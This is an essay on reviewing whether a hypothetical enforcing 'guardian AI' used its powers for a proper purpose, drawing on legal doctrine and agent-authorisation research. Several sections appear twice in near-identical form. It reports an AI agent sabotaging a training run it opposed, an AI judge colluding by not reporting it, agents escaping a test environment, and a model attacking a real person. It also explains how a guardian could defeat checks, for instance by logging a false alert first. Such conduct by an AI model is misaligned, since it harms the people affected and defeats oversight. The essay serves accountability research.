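# External review of whether an enforcing AI used its powers for a proper purpose

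## What would an outside reviewer of an enforcing AI be reviewing?

A guardian AI is an AI system with the power to enforce a framework of basic rules on communities that otherwise live as they choose. The framework might forbid one community from attacking another. No guardian AI exists. If someone built one, the people living under it would want to know whether it used its powers to enforce those rules or for some other purpose.

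The guardian's mandate is the document that gives it its powers, and it has two layers. The first is a permission ceiling, a fixed limit on the guardian's acts that a machine can check without judging why the guardian acted. The second is the purpose test, which requires the guardian to use its permitted powers only for the purposes the mandate names. If the guardian uses a permitted power for any other purpose, it has acted for an improper purpose. A reviewer is a person or body outside the guardian that judges whether this happened.

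An outside reviewer must be independent of the AI under review, and adding a second AI does not by itself ensure this. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. He cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the trace of the agent's actions and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

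### A freeze two days before a vote

In this invented example, a mandate allows the guardian to freeze a computing centre, halting all work on its machines, for up to 72 hours. It may do this only to prevent one community from attacking another. The guardian freezes a centre two days before the community that owns it votes on amending the framework, so if the freeze runs its full length, the machines will still be down when voting opens. The guardian's stated reason is that someone at the centre was preparing an attack.

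A program can immediately check whether a freeze is within the limits on the guardian's power by confirming that the target is a computing centre and that the freeze ends within 72 hours. This freeze passes both checks, and it would pass them whatever the guardian's purpose was.

The purpose test is harder to apply because it asks both whether an attack was coming and whether the guardian acted because of it. A guardian that mistook innocent traffic for an attack made an error, but it was still trying to do its job. Another guardian might detect a real attack that it would have ignored in any other week. It could truthfully cite the attack as a reason for the freeze, even though it acted because of the vote. Courts have had to work out how to treat such mixed motives in cases about human officials. A reviewer of the guardian would face the same difficulty when the threat was credible but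 the timing was suspicious.

The guardian makes 100,000 enforcement decisions a year, or about 274 a day, and 20 of them have an improper purpose, though in real life nobody would know that number. All 20 stay under the permission ceiling. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.98% of the time, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a reviewer. Two better measures are the detection rate, which is the share of improper acts that a reviewer who examines them recognises as improper, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of proper acts that the reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewer who examined every decision with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 1,000 wrong flags a year and at most 20 right ones.

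### Why a program can check the ceiling and not the purpose

Engineers have run into the same division in today's AI agents, which are language models that call tools such as databases and payment services. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) separate two questions that the field tends to lump together under the word "verified". The first is whether an action would follow the rules, by staying under budget and calling only authorised tools, which can be answered yes or no. The second is whether the action would do what the user wanted. They argue that this can only be estimated, because intent has no formal definition to check against. They point to Verifiable Intent, a standard for purchases by AI agents that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It cryptographically ties a purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window. It also carries the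 user's open-ended instructions, with no claim that the cryptography enforces them.

Bhatia and Neuman write about the user's intent, whereas the purpose test concerns the guardian's own aim. The reviewer of a guardian is slightly better placed because the permitted purposes, unlike a user's wishes, are written down. But a written purpose such as "to prevent an attack" only sets the standard, and somebody still has to decide whether a particular freeze met it.

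*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) examines the permission systems in the commercial agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three can restrict which tools or services an agent reaches, but none records in the agent's credentials which task justifies a particular call.

*Faramesh* (2026), a preprint on a control layer for AI agents, explains why a better program of the same kind would not help. The control layer translates whatever the agent intends, *I*, into a standard description of the action, *A*. It then permits, defers or denies the action on the basis of *A*, the policy *P* and the state of the system *S*. An intent to stop an attack and an intent to spoil a vote could both translate into "freeze this centre for 72 hours". If *P* and *S* are also the same, the decision must be the same. The preprint calls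 this the "undecidability of intent correctness", meaning that a check cannot distinguish two cases that give it the same inputs. The result applies only to checks limited to those three inputs. A reviewer who also has the guardian's other decisions, or can rerun this one with the vote removed, has more evidence to judge from.

Secure hardware does not close the gap. It can confirm that the code now running is the code that someone loaded, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that it cannot distinguish an agent reasoning genuinely from one whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked. A reviewer could establish that nobody had altered the guardian's software and still not know whether the guardian imposed the freeze for a proper purpose.

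A tighter ceiling would not be a good substitute for the purpose test. If the mandate had banned all freezes in the week before a vote, it would have prevented the freeze in the example, but would-be attackers would also have known which week to choose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the general difficulty for ordinary agents. A user cannot specify every permission beforehand because there are too many possible actions and they depend too much on context, and many security decisions depend on meaning that purely programmatic rules cannot express.

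Still, a program can do part of the work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each session has a declared task and a list of the resources and types of action that fit it. The program allows an action only if it falls within both the agent's general permissions and this list, so the declaration can restrict the agent's powers but never add to them. For the guardian, an equivalent rule might refuse any freeze of a centre that isn't named in a logged attack alert. I expect such a rule to catch careless abuses, but not a guardian intent on spoiling the vote, which would log a false alert first.

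## What would an outside reviewer of an enforcing AI be reviewing?

A guardian AI is an AI system with the power to enforce basic rules on communities that otherwise live as they choose. One rule might forbid communities from attacking each other, for example. No guardian AI exists, but if someone built one, the people living under it would want to know whether it used its powers to enforce those rules or for some other purpose.

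The guardian gets its powers from a document called its mandate, which has two layers. The first is a permission ceiling, a fixed limit on the guardian's acts that a machine can check without judging why the guardian acted. The second is a purpose test, which requires the guardian to use its permitted powers only for the purposes the mandate names. A guardian that uses a permitted power for any other purpose has acted for an improper purpose. A reviewer is a person or body outside the guardian that judges whether this happened.

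An outside reviewer must be independent of the enforcing AI, and adding a second AI does not by itself ensure this. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. He cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the trace of the agent's actions and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

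### A freeze two days before a vote

In this invented example, a mandate allows the guardian to freeze a computing centre for up to 72 hours, halting all work on its machines. It may do this only to prevent an attack by one community on another. The guardian freezes a centre two days before the community that owns it votes on amending the framework. If the freeze runs its full length, the machines will still be down when voting opens. The guardian's stated reason is that someone at the centre was preparing an attack.

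A program can immediately check whether the freeze is within the ceiling by confirming that the target is a computing centre and that the freeze ends within 72 hours. This freeze meets both conditions, and it would meet them whatever the guardian's purpose was.

The purpose test is harder because the reviewer must establish both whether an attack was on the way and whether the guardian acted because of it. If the guardian mistook innocent traffic for an attack, it made an error but was still trying to do its job. A guardian that spotted a real attack but would have ignored it in any other week can truthfully cite the attack, even though the vote explains the freeze. Courts have had to work out how to treat such mixed motives in cases about human officials. The difficult cases for a reviewer of the guardian are those in which the threat was credible but the timing was suspicious.

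The guardian makes 100,000 enforcement decisions a year, or about 274 a day. Of these, 20 have an improper purpose, though in real life nobody would know that number. All 20 stay under the permission ceiling. Because only one decision in 5,000 is improper, a reviewer who approved every decision would be right 99.98% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of a reviewer. Two better measures are the detection rate, which is the share of examined improper acts that the reviewer recognises as improper, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of proper acts that the reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewer who examined every decision with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 1,000 wrong flags a year and at most 20 right ones.

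### Why a program can check the ceiling and not the purpose

Engineers have run into the same division in today's AI agents, which are language models that call tools such as databases and payment services. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) separate two questions that the field tends to combine under the word "verified". The first is whether an action would follow the rules, by staying under budget and calling only authorised tools, and it has a clear yes or no answer. The second is whether the action would do what the user wanted. They argue that this can only be estimated, because intent has no formal definition to check against. They cite Verifiable Intent, a standard for purchases by AI agents that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. The standard ties a purchase cryptographically to an amount, a merchant and a time window. It also carries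 the user's open-ended instructions, without any claim that the cryptography enforces them.

Bhatia and Neuman write about the user's intent, whereas the purpose test concerns the guardian's own aim. The reviewer of a guardian is slightly better placed, because the permitted purposes are written down, unlike a user's wishes. But a written purpose such as "to prevent an attack" only sets the standard, and someone still has to decide whether a particular freeze met it.

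Commercial permission systems fall well short of that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) covers the agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All of them can restrict which tools or services an agent reaches, but none records in the agent's credentials which task justifies a particular call.

*Faramesh* (2026), a preprint on a control layer for AI agents, explains why a better program of the same kind would not help. The control layer translates the agent's intent, *I*, into a standard description of the action, *A*. It then permits, defers or denies the action based on *A*, the policy *P* and the state of the system *S*. Suppose one agent intends to stop an attack and another intends to spoil a vote, and both intents translate into "freeze this centre for 72 hours". *A*, *P* and *S* are the same in both cases, so the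 decision must be the same too. The preprint calls this inability to distinguish cases with identical inputs the "undecidability of intent correctness". The result applies only to checks limited to those three inputs. A reviewer who also has the guardian's other decisions, or can rerun this one with the vote removed, has more evidence to consider.

Secure hardware does not close this gap. It can confirm that the code now running is the code that someone loaded, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that it cannot distinguish an agent reasoning genuinely from one whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked. A reviewer could establish that nobody had altered the guardian's software and still not know whether the freeze had a proper purpose.

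Tightening the ceiling would not remove the need for a purpose test. A ban on all freezes in the week before a vote would have prevented the freeze in the example, but would-be attackers would also have known which week to choose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the general difficulty for ordinary agents. A user cannot specify every permission beforehand because the possible actions are too numerous and too dependent on context, and many security decisions depend on meaning that purely programmatic rules cannot express.

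Still, a program can do part of the work. In the design that *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets out, each session has a declared task and a list of the resources and types of action that fit it. The program allows an action only if it falls within both the agent's general permissions and this list, so the declaration can only narrow the agent's powers. For the guardian, an equivalent rule might refuse any freeze of a centre that does not appear in a logged attack alert. Such a rule would catch careless abuses, but a guardian intent on spoiling the vote would log the alert first. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a short-lived certificate for each request and acknowledges a similar limit. The certificate supports one decision about one action, and does not prove that later uses of the data serve the purpose.

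### What a log can prove

Some hospitals already run something like a two-layer mandate. They let physicians open any patient's record, so that no one is refused access in an emergency, then audit the accesses for abuse. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, ask what such an audit can establish. In their example, a physician takes an X-ray and forwards it to his own private practice for a further test. US health privacy rules allow this if his purpose is treatment, but not if it is his own profit.

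If the X-ray had already settled the diagnosis, forwarding it added nothing to the treatment, so the auditor can conclude that the physician had some other purpose. If the X-ray was inconclusive, a physician who cared only about the patient would forward it, and so would one who cared only about the fee, so the log would be the same. An auditor can therefore use a log to prove a violation, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance.

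They are fairly relaxed about this because they think such a physician is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons. That is less reassuring for a guardian, which has some choice about which threats to answer. It could respond to every real threat from communities that want to amend the framework and overlook equal threats from communities that do not. Each freeze, taken alone, would fit the permitted purpose. DeBardeleben similarly says that when an agent's authority grows in small steps, each step may look reasonable, and the trend shows only across many decisions.

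### Before, during and after the act

A reviewer can see different things at different times. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia (Application No. 47143/06)*, a 2015 judgment on secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished three stages of review: when the authorities first order the surveillance, while they carry it out, and after it has ended. Review of a guardian's acts can be divided the same way.

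| Kind of review | When it happens | Evidence in the example | What the reviewer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Before the act, which may not begin without approval | The plan to freeze the centre and the stated reason | Whether the freeze happens at all |
| Live monitoring | While the act is under way, with power to pause it | The plan and reason, plus the guardian's conduct and the first effects | The hours that remain |
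| After-the-fact audit | Once the act is complete | The full record, the effects, and patterns across other decisions | Remedies and future decisions |

The reviewer who has to approve the freeze beforehand is in the weakest position to judge its purpose, because the guardian wrote both the plan and the reason for it. A monitor learns a little more each hour during the freeze, and has reason to question its purpose if the guardian keeps the machines down until the polls close even though the threat has passed. Afterward, an auditor can find out whether the alleged attackers existed and whether freezes tend to fall just before votes.

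Tschantz and colleagues concentrate on audits because judging a purpose often requires hindsight. But Surapani and colleagues note that logging after execution, while it supports an audit, cannot prevent an irreversible effect. A community may be unable to rerun its vote, for example. Which review an act should get depends partly on how urgent and how reversible it is.

Gathering more evidence does not make a reviewer certain of intent, either. Bhatia and Neuman observe that anyone can check whether a rule was followed once the event is over, for example by confirming that the freeze lasted 72 hours. Intent can't be confirmed this way at any later point, and people who judge it in hindsight tend to let the outcome influence them. An auditor who knows that an attack was coming may be lenient with a guardian that had been thinking about the vote.

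The stages also need some connection to one another. According to *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a Russian court that authorised an interception had no power to supervise it and did not learn the results. A reviewer in that position cannot find out which of its approvals were mistakes.

### Where the evidence comes from

There is no guardian AI to study, so the evidence has to come from four related subjects. Public law has the longest experience of deciding whether officials used lawful powers for the wrong ends. Its main limit is that it developed to govern human officials, who know that misusing a power may end their careers. DeBardeleben argues that an AI has no career or standing to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Legal review of a guardian AI would have to work without the deterrent of personal loss.

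Intelligence oversight is a practical example of outsiders approving, watching and auditing the use of powers that the targets cannot see. Because of secrecy, the public seldom learns how many abuses the overseers missed, so it is hard to estimate what share of them any of these bodies detects.

Formal work on auditing purposes, such as that of Tschantz and colleagues, defines exactly when a log rules out a purpose. But the method needs a model of the actor's setting, and it assumes that the actor chose the best available plan, so an honest guardian that planned badly could look guilty. The method is also harder to apply when the actor pursues several purposes at once, as in the awkward version of the freeze.

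The only evidence about AI systems acting in the world comes from investigations of AI agents in 2026. DeBardeleben recounts that in July, AI agents escaped their test environment during an OpenAI evaluation and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, so people outside the developer can evidently reconstruct much of what an AI did. But nobody had given those agents public powers for stated purposes, and the investigators were tracing a break-in, which corresponds to a breach of the permission ceiling. A reviewer applying the purpose test starts instead with an act that the guardian was entitled to perform.

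## What makes a purpose improper?

An official can respect every limit on a power and still act unlawfully by using it for the wrong end. Lawyers in common-law countries such as England and New Zealand call this acting for an improper purpose, and French lawyers call it *détournement de pouvoir*, the diversion of a power. In the nineteenth-century *Pariset* case, the French state had made match production a state monopoly and owed compensation to the factories it took over. The finance ministry had a local prefect close one of them under the rules on dangerous factories, which meant the state owed it nothing. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the order because the prefect had used a safety power to save the state money.

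The doctrine also applies to international organisations. *Détournement de pouvoir in International Administrative Law* (Amerasinghe, 1984) reviews rulings by the tribunals that hear staff complaints against bodies such as the World Bank. These tribunals apply the doctrine even where no written rule forbids improper motives. Their version covers malice and unjustified discrimination between groups, so it would cover a guardian that enforced a rule only against communities it disfavoured.

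The closest parallel to the freeze is a company law case, *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (UK Supreme Court, 2015). JKX's directors believed that two shareholders, who together held 39% of the shares, were secretly cooperating to take control. The company's rules let the board suspend a shareholder's votes if it had reasonable cause to believe that the shareholder had given false answers to questions about its holdings. Six days before the annual meeting, the board suspended both shareholders' votes, which made resolutions that the pair could have blocked likely to pass.

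The trial judge accepted that the board had reasonable cause to think the answers were false, so the power was available. He also found that most of the directors had used it mainly to get the resolutions through, and cancelled the suspension. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, but the Supreme Court restored it. The power existed to obtain information, to protect shareholders from voting in ignorance and to penalise non-disclosure, not to decide the outcome of a vote.

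Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading judgment, distinguished a purpose from a foreseen effect. A director may know that a decision will bring a side benefit, and even welcome it, without acting to get it. Similarly, a guardian does not fail the purpose test merely because it predicted that its freeze would disrupt the vote.

### When the guardian had two purposes

Courts disagree about what to do when an official had both a proper and an improper purpose. Under the strictest approach, any improper purpose invalidates the decision. Crown Law's *Are you acting for a proper purpose?*, guidance from the New Zealand government's legal office, comes close to this. It warns that an improper purpose can invalidate a decision if it materially influenced the outcome, even if the official also had a proper one. After the Canterbury earthquakes, a minister used recovery powers partly to settle planning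 questions about urban boundaries and airport noise. The High Court set aside the minister's directions, although they also had legitimate purposes.

Under the more lenient "but for" test, a decision is improper only if the official would not have made it without the improper purpose. Lord Sumption favoured this test for directors. In his view, a director breaches the duty to use powers "only" for their proper purposes if an improper purpose has any influence, but a court should undo the decision only if the breach changed the outcome. Only one of the other four judges agreed with this part of his reasoning. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the other three preferred not to decide the point, so it is unsettled in UK company law.

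The third approach looks for the dominant purpose. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes that the Convention does not allow. The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), which Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, describes as creating an entirely new standard for mixed purposes. The court's *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) explains that an ulterior purpose now breaches the article only if it predominated, meaning that it was what truly drove the authorities. Eight of the judges, including Raimondi and Spano, wrote in a partial dissent that Article 18 should apply only in the most serious cases.

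To see where the tests differ, suppose the guardian freezes a centre whenever its reasons for doing so total at least 10 points, and a reviewer could somehow read the points. The attack and the vote each contribute some of the points.

| Points for the attack | Points for the vote | Any improper purpose | "But for" | Dominant purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | Improper, if 1 point is material | Proper | Proper |
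| 8 | 3 | Improper | Improper | Proper |
| 12 | 20 | Improper | Proper | Improper |
| 3 | 9 | Improper | Improper | Improper |

In the case of a real attack that the guardian would have ignored in any other week, the attack had 8 points and the vote had 3. The attack mattered more to the guardian, but it would not have frozen the centre without the vote. With 12 points for the attack and 20 for the vote, the guardian cared more about the vote but would have frozen the centre for the attack alone.

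In the last column, the dominant purpose means the weightiest one. Lord Sumption rejected that reading, partly because a person whose reasons all favour the same decision never has to rank them. He took the dominant purpose to be the one that accounted for the decision, which makes the last two columns nearly the same. Hong Kong's courts have also moved towards his reading. CLIC's *Frustrating legislative purpose & achieving improper purpose*, a page on a Hong Kong legal information site, explains that a purpose is not dominant if the official would have used the power regardless of it.

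It seems sensible to apply two of these tests to the guardian, one to its freezes and one to the guardian itself. The "but for" test suits deciding whether a freeze should stand, because cancelling a freeze that the attack fully justified would leave the intended victims exposed. But any improper purpose should be enough to start an investigation of the guardian. Courts tolerate harmless improprieties by directors partly because they are wary of interfering in how people run companies. A guardian makes decisions constantly, and an improper purpose that made no difference to one decision may determine the next.

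A purpose can also change during an act. Georgian authorities held Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, before trial. According to 1TV's *Strasbourg Court releases decision over former Georgian PM Vano Merabishvili*, the court found that his detention began as part of a proper criminal investigation. Officials later took him covertly from his cell for late-night questioning, and the main purpose of holding him became to get information about one politician's death and another's bank accounts. A freeze might likewise begin as a response to an attack and become improper at hour 30, if the guardian learned that the threat was over and kept the machines off because of the vote.

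### An honest misreading and a hidden aim

A guardian can act for an improper purpose and be honest about it. It might read "to prevent an attack" as covering any vote that could weaken the framework's defences, and freeze the centre to stop such a vote. If it said so openly, its error would be misreading its mandate, rather than getting the facts wrong or citing an attack to hide that it wanted to influence the vote.

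Courts often treat misreading and concealment alike when they decide whether an act should stand. In Hong Kong, CLIC notes, the use of a power for the wrong purpose is invalid whether the cause was an improper motive or an honest mistake. The directors in *Eclairs* lost even though nobody challenged their good faith. Treating them alike is reasonable from the point of view of the community whose machines are off, since it suffers the same harm either way.

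If the guardian misread its mandate, someone should correct the reading and check earlier decisions that relied on it, because every copy of the guardian probably shares the error. If the guardian had a hidden aim, reviewers can no longer trust its stated reasons, and correcting it may only teach it what to hide.

The guardian's behaviour after a correction may help to tell these apart. The European Court of Human Rights considers whether officials already knew that a practice was incompatible with the Convention. In an especially blatant French case, the Conseil d'État annulled a minister's dismissal of the head of the Comédie-Française, the state theatre. The minister then amended the general rules for the post and made the same appointment again, and the court annulled the new rules as well. If a guardian kept finding new grounds for freezes before votes after being corrected, it would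 be hard to excuse its conduct as a misunderstanding.

### Judging the act or the reason for it

A mandate could set an objective test that ignores the guardian's aims. The reviewer would ask only whether the permitted purpose could justify the act. For the freeze, that means asking whether the evidence of an attack warranted 72 hours of downtime. This test has several advantages. The reviewer needs facts about the threat but no theory of how the guardian thinks, and the guardian can't pass by writing a persuasive reason. If the attack was real, the test also protects the people the attack was aimed at, whatever the guardian thought about the vote.

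Two of the three Court of Appeal judges in *Eclairs* similarly saw no further limit on the board's power to suspend the votes once it reasonably believed that the answers were false. They doubted that anyone had intended a detailed enquiry into directors' minds during a fast-moving takeover fight. The UK Supreme Court replied that this would let directors suspend votes even when they attached no importance to the missing information. The same objection applies to a guardian that chooses which real attacks to stop, since each intervention would pass an objective test.

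Lord Sumption was also unpersuaded by the concern about speed. The trial began within seven weeks, and in the meantime the company let the shareholders vote without prejudice to the outcome. A review that takes seven weeks to reach trial would be too slow to help against a 72-hour freeze, unless the reviewer can protect the community's vote in a similar way while the dispute continues.

Under a subjective test, the reviewer looks for the actual reason for the decision. In principle, this would catch the selective guardian. Lord Sumption considered the test for directors "necessarily subjective", because a director who abuses a power acts within its scope, and only the reason makes the act wrong. The guardian's reason also predicts its next decision better than the facts of one attack do. The main objection is that nobody can observe a motive. In a 1938 Australian case that Lord Sumption quoted,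 the judge Owen Dixon warned that such an inquiry opens up "an almost infinite analysis of the fears and desires" behind human conduct. With an AI, the stated reason may also differ from whatever led to the act.

Courts have avoided some of these problems by using objective evidence to answer the subjective question. In *Howard Smith Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd*, a 1974 case on appeal from New South Wales, four directors testified that they had issued new shares solely to raise capital. The company needed capital, but not critically, and normally borrowed it. The trial judge rejected their evidence and found that they had mainly wanted to dilute the holdings of shareholders who opposed a takeover bid. The appeal judges agreed.

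A reviewer could examine the freeze in the same way, by asking how urgent the threat was and whether the guardian normally responds to such threats with something milder. It makes sense to start with the objective question of whether the evidence of an attack could justify the freeze. If it could not, the reviewer can lift the freeze without examining motive. The reviewer then needs to examine motive, which is harder, only for freezes that the evidence could justify.

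### Purpose in a system with many copies

None of these courts had to decide whether the decision-maker was capable of having a purpose. Lord Sumption required the purposes to be ones the directors actually had in mind. It is unclear whether an AI has anything equivalent, but a reviewer may not need to settle that. The reviewer can instead treat an effect as one of the guardian's purposes if expecting that effect changed what the guardian did. On this test, spoiling the vote was one of its purposes if it would have left the centre running had it expected the freeze not to affect the vote.

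The definition has to refer to the freeze's expected effect on the vote, not just to the vote itself. Suppose traffic at the centre surges before every vote and the guardian mistakes the surge for an attack. The freeze would not have happened without the vote, but the guardian wasn't trying to influence the vote. It would have reacted to the same surge if the community had been voting on paper somewhere else. Formal models of purpose as planning partly address the separate problem of testing for this in practice.

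An AI may also decide the same case differently on different runs. Suppose reviewers rerun the decision 100 times with a freeze that would disrupt the vote and 100 times with one that would not, and the guardian freezes the centre 60 times in the first set and 30 times in the second. The prospect of disrupting the vote doubled the chance of a freeze, so roughly half of the 60 freezes are due to it. But the "but for" question has no definite yes or no answer for the one freeze that actually happened, so the mandate would have to specify how large a difference counts.

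*Eclairs* gives some guidance on decisions made by several people. Seven directors took part in the vote to suspend. The trial judge found that four of them mainly wanted to influence the meeting, one mainly wanted the information, and one gave both about equal importance. No one questioned the seventh about purpose because the court ran short of time. The judge treated the majority's purpose as the board's purpose.

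Counting individual decision-makers makes less sense when they are copies of one AI. A thousand copies of the same model may share the same bias, so their agreement is worth much less than that of a thousand independent people. Copies may also divide the work. One copy might inflate a threat rating because of the vote and pass it to a second copy, which orders the freeze in good faith. A reviewer who examined only the second copy would find nothing wrong. It would be better to treat all the contributing copies as a single decision-maker and ask whether the freeze would have happened if none of them had had the improper aim.

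### Who has to prove it

Courts seldom find an improper purpose. Between 2017 and 2020, litigants alleged *détournement de pouvoir* in about 200 cases before the Conseil d'État, and none succeeded on that ground. French courts tend to uphold a decision that had both a lawful and an unlawful motive, and a decision is often easier to attack on other grounds. *Judicial Review of Improper Purposes and Irrelevant Considerations* (1976) describes a tendency among English judges to ask instead whether the official considered irrelevant factors, because improper purpose was so hard to define.

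Discrimination is easier to prove when it appears in the text of a rule. Amerasinghe found that international tribunals had struck down staff rules for discriminating by sex, but knew of none struck down for any other abuse of purpose. A long run of reviews without an adverse finding would therefore be weak evidence that a guardian had behaved well.

Part of the difficulty is that the burden of proof traditionally falls on the person complaining. In Hong Kong, that person must show that officials who claimed to be following the statute were really pursuing something else. The European Court of Human Rights used to presume that governments acted in good faith. According to Verfassungsblog (2017), applicants in practice needed direct proof of an illegitimate purpose, such as a written agreement, which was exceptionally hard to get.

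The European Court of Human Rights has since dropped that presumption, and as a general rule neither side now carries the burden of proof. The judges can ask a government for documents, draw inferences if it withholds them without a good explanation, and consider a pattern of similar cases. They still require proof beyond reasonable doubt, although strong and consistent inferences can supply it. Merabishvili failed to prove that the authorities had detained him chiefly to keep him out of politics, even though the court found the suspicion understandable. *When is a state's hidden agenda proven?* argues that the current test is unclear and encourages a higher standard of proof, largely to the disadvantage of applicants.

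A frozen community would be in a weaker position than most of these applicants, because the guardian would hold nearly all the evidence. But the guardian should not have to prove that its purpose was proper. Logs can almost never prove compliance, as Tschantz and colleagues argued, so a guardian with that burden would lose cases in which it had stopped a real attack.

Suspicious timing should not be enough for a finding either. Suppose that half of the guardian's 20 improper decisions a year fall just before a vote, compared with 1% of its nearly 100,000 proper ones. That gives 10 improper decisions and about 1,000 proper ones. Improper decisions are 50 times as likely as proper ones to fall just before a vote, but a decision made then still has only about a 1% chance of being improper.

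It is still a good enough reason to ask questions. A fair rule might require the community to point to something that needs explaining, such as the timing. The guardian would then have to produce the full record behind its decision, not only its stated reason, since courts have learned to be wary of pretexts. If it could not, the reviewer should be free to hold that against it. The Conseil d'État did much the same in the *Barel* case. A minister had barred candidates with suspected communist leanings from a civil service entrance exam, and when he refused to hand over the file behind his decision, the court quashed the decision.

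## Can a reviewer find out what purpose an AI acted for?

Even with the full record of a freeze, a reviewer has to infer the guardian's purpose. One way is to look only at the guardian's actions and ask what purpose they would serve. Tschantz and colleagues turned this into a formal test. They reason that an agent acts for a purpose by planning to achieve it, so an act is for a purpose if it belongs to a best available plan for that purpose and the rest of the plan would achieve less without it.

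An act can pass this test without being necessary. Suppose the guardian could stop an attack by freezing either of two centres. Neither freeze is necessary, because freezing the other centre would also work. But once the guardian has chosen a centre, the attack would succeed if that freeze were dropped from the plan, so the freeze is not redundant. An act can also be for a purpose that it fails to achieve. A freeze that had a good chance of stopping an attack was still for prevention, even if the attack succeeded.

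### Comparing the freeze with the best plan

The auditor first describes the guardian's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state and the probability of each result. A reward, *r*, measures how well an action serves the permitted purpose. A discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a plan takes action *a* in state *s*, its value from there is

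*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*s′*) × *V*(*s′*)

The sum is the average value of the possible next states *s′*, weighted by probability. The best plans have the highest value. If two plans are equally good but one merely adds steps to the other, Tschantz and colleagues discard the longer one.

The auditor then works out every sequence of events that the remaining plans could produce and compares each with the log. If none matches, the guardian was not simply following a best plan for the permitted purpose. If any matches, the audit is inconclusive.

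Suppose the mandate requires an inspection before the freeze, and the inspection alone prevents the attack with probability 0.90. If adding the freeze leaves the probability at 0.90, the freeze is redundant. A guardian planning only to prevent the attack would have stopped after the inspection, so a reviewer who finds the freeze in the log can rule out that this was the guardian's only purpose.

If the freeze raises the probability to 0.95, the best plan for preventing the attack includes the freeze. But a guardian acting only to spoil the vote would also carry out the inspection that the mandate requires and then freeze the centre. It would leave the same log as a guardian trying to prevent the attack. Tschantz and colleagues say that an agent in this position has "tenable deniability".

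The verdict therefore depends on a difference of five percentage points. By a standard statistical calculation, the reviewer would need about 435 comparable attacks handled each way to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few reviewers would have that many, so most would probably have to rely on estimates, some of them from the guardian itself.

The reviewer also has to decide what the reward includes. If only prevention counts, a freeze that raises the probability of prevention from 0.900 to 0.901 passes the test, even though the community loses three days of work. The mandate could also count downtime as a loss. If a 72-hour freeze counted as a loss of 0.02, it would be justified only if it raised the probability by more than 0.02.

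A reviewer can prove more from a log when the rule forbids a purpose. Suppose the mandate also prohibited the guardian from ever using a freeze to influence a vote. If the guardian lifted the freeze after 12 hours, well before voting opened, and the downtime could not have affected the vote, no sensible plan for influencing the vote would include that freeze. The reviewer could then conclude from the log that the guardian complied with this rule, provided the reviewer's model was right. Mandates would be more useful if they named the purposes their drafters most want to exclude as well as those they permit.

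### Mistaken planners and mixed purposes

The planning test assumes that the guardian chose the best plan, so it can flag an honest mistake, such as believing that the freeze would raise the chance of prevention to 0.95 when the true figure was 0.90. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to model what the guardian knew at the time. A test for the forbidden purpose could also miss a guardian that tried to spoil the vote but did so clumsily, because its actions would not match the best plan for that purpose.

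A different problem arises when someone acts for several purposes at once. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a man in Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a Washington conference that will pay for his travel. He would rather drive than fly, but he has time to attend both only if he flies. If he had only one of them to attend, he would drive. If an act counts as being for a purpose whenever it would not have happened without that purpose, then each flight is for both the meeting and the lecture, and the conference should, oddly, help pay for his flight to New York.

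By this rule, the guardian acted for both purposes in the freeze where the attack contributed 8 points and the vote contributed 3, because that case has the same structure.

The log alone does not show what would have happened if one of the purposes had been absent. A reviewer has to guess this for a human official's decision, but may be able to run an AI's decision again to find out.

### Replaying a decision with one fact changed

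A replay test reruns a decision in simulation with one fact changed, to see whether the AI acts differently. The most detailed example concerns an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing AI models on cybersecurity exercises with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

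Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that mistaken belief explained the attack. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and applied up to 16 edits to it, which indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

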